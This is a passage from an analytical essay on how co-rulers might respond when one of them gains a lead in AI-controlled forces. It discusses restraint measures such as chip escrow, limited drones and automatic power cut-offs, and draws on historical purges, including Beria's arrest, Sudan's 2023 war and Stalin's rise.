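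Defences are more dependable than most of the alternatives because they work even if B doesn't believe anything A says. But Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that defenders pay most of the cost in advance and that an attacker can choose any weak point that remains. B could protect ten data centres and still be vulnerable when he dines at the palace. Defences also deter an attacker poorly if he loses almost nothing by trying, even when he will probably fail.

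### Promising not to destroy a colleague

A could instead keep his lead and try to convince B and C that he won't use it to destroy them. Patell and Guest explore this strategy of restraint for the United States. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make such threats easy.

If A promised to spare the lives of his co-rulers, B and C, that would solve only part of the problem. They also fear that he will later demand most of the prize, which he could do without breaking his promise.

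Restraint would help more if B and C mainly feared a later purge, and they wouldn't have to be certain of it. In the earlier example, fear of death or prison was a reason to fight A now only if they put the chance of a later purge above about 44%. If A could lower their estimate from 60% to 30%, the same fear would become a reason to leave him alone. Patell and Guest similarly think restraint is much more feasible when rivals are unsure what a leading state could or would want to do. The assurance may need to last only until the rivals catch up.

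They describe two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. Once a state has powerful AI, a penalty that looks enormous today may seem trivial. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take over or because power changes the current ones. B may trust A after knowing him for twenty years and still not trust how A will behave once he commands an army of machines.

Expensive gestures don't solve this. Suppose A burned a billion dollars to prove his goodwill. A ruler who secretly planned to destroy his colleagues would burn the money too, because he would gain even more than a well-meaning ruler by avoiding a purge this year. Patell and Guest show in a simple model that such spending can't distinguish the two kinds of ruler.

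A penalty for breaking the promise can work if it at least equals what A would gain by breaking it. For the United States, Patell and Guest suggest public commitments and more congressional control over the use of force. A could make public commitments too, but he has no Congress or voters to punish him for breaking them. Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave. A could add a similar line about respecting his colleagues, but his engineers could easily delete it.

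### Chips as a hostage

Patell and Guest's more speculative measures are physical, and an individual ruler could copy some of them. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the owner loses if he breaks the agreement. They suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips somewhere it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

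A could do this with the 25,000 chips he has ordered. The table compares a deposit with the gift described earlier, again assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the chips it can use in a fight.

| What happens to the new chips | A's chips in a fight | B and C's chips | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps them all | 35,000 | 15,000 | 0.70 |
| A gives B and C 10,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 0.50 |
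| A deposits 20,000, and the holder destroys them when a fight starts | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0.50 |
| A deposits 20,000, and B and C seize them | 15,000 | 35,000 | 0.30 |

A has to deposit twice as many chips as he would have to give away, but in peacetime he can still use all 35,000. The deposit also avoids the timing problem. A can send the first 20,000 chips straight to the holder without making B and C stronger, so he isn't more vulnerable in the meantime. This works only if the holder can destroy the chips but not use them. If B and C could seize them, they would have a good reason to start a fight.

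The deposit may have to grow, because A can use the chips to develop better models, which would make his remaining 15,000 more dangerous. A might also try to recapture the deposit on the night he attacks, but he would have to succeed in both places at once, because the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as the attack began.

Another measure is to build weapons that can't attack first. A drone that fires only after an enemy has fired has to identify who started the fight, and both sides would look for ways to fool it. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit is simpler, because the drone only has to track its own location. A's drones could defend his compound but would shut down if they left it. B would have to inspect them regularly and check that A wasn't building a second fleet without the limit.

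A could also agree to a switch that automatically cuts the power to his data centres if he attacks a colleague. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The switch would need very reliable evidence of an attack. Otherwise B could fake an attack, wait for A's machines to shut down, and then arrest him.

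## What past ruling groups did when one member was gaining strength

Many ruling groups have had to decide what to do about a member who was growing stronger, though none has yet had AI forces to lock with shared keys or chips to deposit with a third party. If the argument for preventive purges is right, we would expect that some of these groups purged the member because they thought he would become stronger still.

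The best statistics on purges cover dictators who remove subordinates. The only evidence on colleagues who remove an equal comes from individual cases, and the motives in most of them are disputed.

### Purging while it is safe

A ruler who purges officers when a coup looks likely can set off the coup he fears. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. The army refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours it had arrested Sharif.

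Sudduth (2016) argued in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators purge when a coup would probably fail. Suppose a dictator's officers are disorganised, so a coup would succeed only 20% of the time this year, but 50% of the time next year, once they have recovered. If he dismisses some of them now, the rest will be weaker next year. They will tolerate this as long as their chance next year is at least 20%, because they would do no better by rebelling now. So he weakens them to exactly that point, and they never recover. If they are already at their strongest, he leaves them alone.

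Sudduth used news reports and country histories to record when 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries purged their armed forces or security services between 1969 and 2003. The leaders carried out purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years.

She also needed a measure of when officers were temporarily weak, and used the period just after a coup. A successful coup shows that enough armed men support the new ruler, so few will join a plot against him until that information is out of date. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in a coup in 1969, and a few months later he dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them organised a coup, but other officers refused to join it, and Nimeiry's side executed him.

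The table shows Sudduth's estimates as odds ratios, comparing dictators who took power in a coup with other dictators who had ruled for just as long. A value of 3.0 means the odds were three times as high for those who took power in a coup.

| Year in power | Odds of losing power in a coup | Odds of purging the military |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

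Dictators who had just taken power in a coup were unusually safe and purged unusually often. Both effects faded. The difference in safety was statistically significant only before the third year, and the difference in purges only before the sixth.

Sudduth's second test covered all dictators. She estimated each one's risk of losing power in a coup in a given year and compared it with the usual risk in his country. When the risk was one percentage point lower, the odds of a purge were about 8% to 11% higher. One point is a large change, since the yearly risk in her illustrations stays below about 3%. Dictators also tended to purge higher-ranking officers when the risk was low.

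This result fits the preventive motive much better than the preemptive one, because if dictators mostly purged people who were about to strike, purges would be most common when the danger was greatest. The result also supports the earlier suggestion that a temporary fault in A's data centres could get him purged.

Revenge could also explain these purges, so Sudduth left out purges of officers who had fought against the coup. When she also left out officers with ties to the old government, the odds of a purge in the first year were still about 2.4 times as high. Men who seize power by force may be more ruthless, but that wouldn't explain why the effect fades.

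Sudduth's claim that new rulers are safe is more open to doubt. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2023) contrasts it with Londregan and Poole's older finding that a successful coup makes another one more likely for up to six years. Sudduth's measure of risk also can't distinguish officers who are too weak to rebel from officers who are content.

Her dictators already command the state and purge people who would have to organise before they could resist, whereas B and C would themselves have to organise against an equal who might well beat them. Her officers were also only returning to their usual strength, while A is expected to become stronger than he has ever been.

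The study is therefore better evidence about what a ruler who is already ahead would do than about whether the others would attack him first. If A has a lead and expects B and C to catch up, B and C are temporarily weak in the way Sudduth describes, and her results suggest that A would purge them while they are weak.

### Whom rulers remove, and what holds them back

Dictators are most likely to purge the people who most resemble co-rulers. For *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (2021), Goldring and Matthews collected data on 572 members of 16 ruling bodies, including the Soviet Politburo and the Nazi cabinet. Dictators purged 32% of the members who were there when the regime began, compared with 11% of those who joined later. The original members had bargained for their positions when the dictator was weak, had filled their ministries with their own followers, and knew one another well enough to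 plot.

In *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, Goldring and Matthews studied 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that had come to power in coups. Among members with a military or security background, dictators purged 17% of those who had been leading plotters in the coup and only 4% of the others. Dictators purged 14% of the civilians who had not been leading plotters. Goldring and Matthews think dictators spare most military and security members because they need their help against uprisings and foreign enemies. A ruler whose AI systems could defend against those threats would have less reason to spare these members.

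These numbers are small, as dictators purged only 31 of the 289 members. The researchers had predicted that civilian plotters would be in the most danger, but there were only nine, and dictators purged one. They chose both samples by hand to cover different kinds of regime, so the percentages may not hold for dictatorships in general.

Fear of retaliation also restrains rulers. Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew, the deputy defence minister, feared he would be next and overthrew Macías in 1979. Goldring writes in *Purges* that purges help a dictator early in his rule but weaken him after a long time in power.

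Imprisoning a rival provokes less retaliation than executing him, and it is safer for the dictator than exiling him. Trotsky, for example, kept attacking Stalin in writing from exile. Dictators imprisoned half of the founders they purged but only 18% of the other members. Goldring and Matthews suggest that prison works partly because a prisoner's followers have to find new patrons. Machines that obeyed only the prisoner might not do that.

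Sometimes the rising ruler purged a colleague who tried to stop him. When four commanders took power in Chile in 1973, each had one vote, decisions had to be unanimous, and the chairmanship was supposed to rotate. Augusto Pinochet, the first chairman, pushed the others into giving up rotation and accepting majority rule. Gustavo Leigh, who commanded the air force, had seen power shifting to Pinochet and began working against him, but Pinochet still expelled him from the junta.

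### The arrest of Beria

The clearest case of colleagues removing a powerful equal is the arrest of Lavrentii Beria. When Stalin died in March 1953, a small group took over the Soviet Union. Georgii Malenkov became premier, Viacheslav Molotov became foreign minister, and Nikita Khrushchev worked in the party's central apparatus. Beria ran the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which included the political police, and controlled the nuclear weapons programme. On 26 June, army officers arrested him at a meeting in the Kremlin. A special court sentenced him to death that December.

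Beria's colleagues had reason to expect his power to grow. McColgan's *Stalin is Dead! Examining the Post-Stalin Succession Crisis* describes him as the most likely successor in the months after Stalin's death. The political scientist Joseph Torigian writes in *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* that Beria's reforms were popular. Beria had banned torture and proposed letting people live where they liked, and his colleagues feared that such policies would make him too powerful. At a party meeting after his arrest, transcribed in *Beria is Condemned*, an official complained that Beria had been appointing and removing people without the Central Committee's permission.

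Beria was also gaining influence over the armed forces. He threatened to remove the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, who later said that Beria had been collecting information about rocket weapons behind his back. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled that Malenkov, although he was premier, knew nothing about the work on thermonuclear weapons until after Beria's arrest. Of these cases, this is probably the closest to a ruler having a private lead in a decisive technology. Torigian thinks Beria's growing influence over the military was probably a significant reason the plotters decided they could no longer wait.

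But Beria posed much of this danger from the start. He had files that could incriminate his colleagues, and they believed he was listening to their conversations. Khrushchev wrote that if they had raised the matter openly, Beria could have ordered his guards to arrest them. Beria would have had this first-strike advantage even if his power had stopped growing.

Khrushchev also warned of an imminent attack. He told Malenkov that special divisions were on their way to Moscow, and he told others that Beria was preparing a coup. Torigian found no reliable evidence of this. Molotov later called the story foolishness but admitted that they had believed it. "He was dangerous," he said. "And we could not take a risk." So the arrest was partly preventive and partly preemptive, and the memoirs don't show which motive mattered more.

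The plotters also considered a milder plan. A draft of Malenkov's speech for the meeting proposed only removing Beria as deputy premier and putting him in charge of the oil industry. Another member of the leadership, Anastas Mikoian, said this was all he had agreed to. Molotov thought dismissing Beria would not be enough. Beria might have been able to take revenge if the police were still loyal to him, so Molotov's view fits the argument that colleagues purge a man when they can't trust any smaller settlement to last.

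The main rival explanation is a dispute over policy. Many memoirs say Beria fell because he wanted to abandon socialism in East Germany. Torigian rejects this because documents released since then show that Beria and Molotov held quite similar views.

Another explanation is that Beria's opponents finally had an opportunity. Deutscher (1953) thought nobody could challenge Beria and Malenkov while their new policies were popular. East German workers rose up on 17 June, nine days before the arrest. If the uprising damaged Beria, his colleagues struck when he was temporarily weak, which is when Sudduth's model would predict a purge.

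Afterwards, the group made sure that nobody inherited Beria's power. They cut thousands of jobs at his ministry and later put the security service under closer party control. But this didn't keep them equal. While worrying about Beria's control of the police, they had overlooked Khrushchev, who controlled the party. His formal position had been among the weakest, but he became the dominant leader within a few years and removed Malenkov and Molotov from the leadership in 1957.

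### Sudan's two armies

In Sudan, two generals openly disputed how fast power would shift. They held most of the power after a coup in October 2021. Abdel Fattah al-Burhan commanded the army, and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, commanded the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group with its own recruits and income from gold. In December 2022 both men signed an agreement with civilian politicians that was supposed to merge the Rapid Support Forces into the army.

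The army wanted to merge the two forces over about two years, and Hemedti wanted to take ten. They also disagreed about who would command his troops in the meantime. Civilian leaders hoped to sign a final agreement in early April 2023, but the two forces started fighting in Khartoum on 15 April.

The earlier model suggests why the timetable could matter so much. Suppose each side would have a 50% chance of winning a fight before the merger, and the army would have a 90% chance after it. Suppose also that a fight would destroy 10% of the prize and the discount factor is 0.9. By the earlier test for slow shifts, Hemedti would fight if the army's discounted future chance of winning exceeded its present chance by more than 0.11.

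If the merger takes two years, the difference over those two years is 0.9² × 0.9 − 0.5, or about 0.23, so he fights. If it takes ten years, the army's chance rises by only four percentage points a year. The difference is then negative however far ahead he looks, so he doesn't fight.

The army had the opposite worry. Hemedti would have kept a separate force for ten years that could keep recruiting and making money, and he might then have refused to complete the merger. Each side could therefore believe that waiting would weaken it, much as France and Prussia did before their war in 1870.

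There is little evidence that either general reasoned this way. Hemedti's troops had moved towards an air base at Merowe a few days before the war, and both sides had been gathering forces in the capital, so either could have feared an immediate attack. Each says the other fired first. Some Sudanese politicians blame officers from the former regime, who wanted to stop civilians from taking power. The generals were also competing for businesses and foreign support, so they had reasons to fight whatever the timetable.

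The model does not easily explain the scale of the destruction. The war has wrecked much of Khartoum and driven more than ten million people from their homes. In the example, Hemedti would have accepted even the two-year merger if he had known that a fight would destroy more than about 19% of the prize. Both generals probably expected a short war. If so, the shift in power may explain why they were ready to fight, but they must also have badly underestimated how much the fighting would destroy.

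If rulers A, B and C agreed to avoid a purge by putting all their drones under one command, each would have to give up his own before he knew whether the others would keep their word. Whoever expected to lose most from the merger would have a reason to fight before it was finished.

### Stalin's colleagues

Several of the men who agreed to arrest Beria had helped Stalin defeat his colleagues in the 1920s, and they knew how that had ended. The Communist Party made Stalin its general secretary in April 1922. The job looked administrative, but it gave him a large say in who ran the party's local branches. Those officials influenced who went to the party congresses that elected the leadership, so each appointment could make the next one easier.

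In notes from December 1922 and January 1923, Lenin, who was seriously ill, warned Stalin's colleagues that Stalin had gathered enormous power and said the party should move him to another post. A few historians doubt that Lenin dictated these notes. In the summer of 1923, Grigorii Zinoviev, Nikolai Bukharin and others discussed how to limit Stalin's power. Zinoviev, Bukharin and Trotsky then got seats on the bureau that handled appointments, but they rarely went to its meetings. When party leaders considered Lenin's notes in May 1924, Zinoviev and his ally Lev Kamenev argued for keeping Stalin in his post.

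They were more afraid of Trotsky, who had led the Red Army in the civil war and was still in charge of it. Many Bolsheviks knew that the French Revolution had ended with a general in power and thought theirs might too. The campaign that drove Trotsky from his post in January 1925 was probably the most preventive of the decade's purges, but it targeted the wrong man. Trotsky gave up the army without trying to use it.

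When Kamenev openly called for Stalin's removal at the party congress of December 1925, Stalin's supporters already controlled most of the delegations, and the opposition lost by 559 votes to 65. Zinoviev and Kamenev then joined forces with Trotsky, whom they had just helped to weaken, and the party expelled all three in late 1927. Bukharin, who had sided with Stalin against them, secretly warned Kamenev in July 1928 that Stalin would destroy them all. Bukharin lost his seat in the Politburo in November 1929.

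Most of these men eventually saw that Stalin was dangerous, but at different times. Each had earlier thought himself safer with Stalin than with someone else, like C when he has to choose between A and B. Together, they could probably have removed Stalin easily in 1923. By 1928, Bukharin was looking for allies among people he had helped expel.

Fear of one another doesn't fully explain why the other Bolshevik leaders failed to stop Stalin. Bukharin had an ordinary political reason to support him, since the two agreed about economic policy until 1928. The party's 1921 ban on factions also made it risky to organise against anyone. Stalin offered to resign more than once, and the Central Committee turned him down, which suggests its members didn't expect what he did in the 1930s, when he had Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin shot.

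Stalin's power was also harder to see than Beria's. It came from his control over appointments, whereas everyone knew that Beria had armed men and secret files. A lead in AI may be similarly hard to see, at least until someone installs the better systems in drones.

### What the record leaves out

The historical record may overstate how often colleagues purge a rising member. People write books about Stalin because of what he did once he had won. If a member of another ruling group grew stronger, asked for a bigger share and got it, historians may never have noticed. Suppose one member gains strength in each of 100 ruling groups, and his colleagues purge him in ten and accept a peaceful shift in the other 90. If historians record 90% of the purges but only 20% of the peaceful shifts, they will know of nine purges and 18 peaceful shifts. Colleagues will then appear to purge a rising member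 a third of the time, when the true figure is a tenth.

The opposite error, overlooking a preventive motive, is also possible. If a ruler doesn't build up his strength because he fears a purge, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, the record shows neither a buildup nor a purge, even though the preventive motive changed what he did.

The statistics also miss some of the most secretive regimes. Sudduth left out ten countries, including North Korea and East Germany, because she couldn't find enough information. *Purging Militaries* describes an expanded version of her data, which lists 1,007 purges between 1965 and 2005 and covers 566 leaders, some of whom never purged anyone. This version counts every removal of an officer by a dictator as a purge, even for incompetence. By that definition, about a quarter of authoritarian countries had a purge in an average year. Under Sudduth's stricter definition,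 purges occurred in only 10% of leader-years.

The new data list reasons for each purge, such as plotting or disagreement over policy. One reason, that a rival was popular and might become a threat, is close to a preventive motive. But a dictator may accuse a rival of corruption when he fears the rival's future strength, or of plotting when he simply dislikes him. Researchers who rely on news reports can't always tell the stated reason from the real one.

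Even participants change their stories. In July 1953 Malenkov was one of the main speakers against Beria, and *Transcript of the CPSU CC Plenum Meetings Regarding Beria's Views* records him using East Germany as part of the case. By January 1955 Malenkov was losing power himself, and in the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning*, Khrushchev says Malenkov had been entirely on Beria's side over Germany. In a statement the following month, also published by the Wilson Center, the party said Malenkov had helped stop Beria only under the influence of others. Neither man's account is good evidence of what the group feared in June 1953.

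None of these rulers had AI-controlled forces, and every purge depended on people who could have refused to take part. Malenkov said that one marshal did refuse to arrest Beria before another officer agreed. The political police didn't fight to free Beria after his arrest, probably because the army already held him and they didn't want a civil war, but machines that obeyed only him might have fought anyway.
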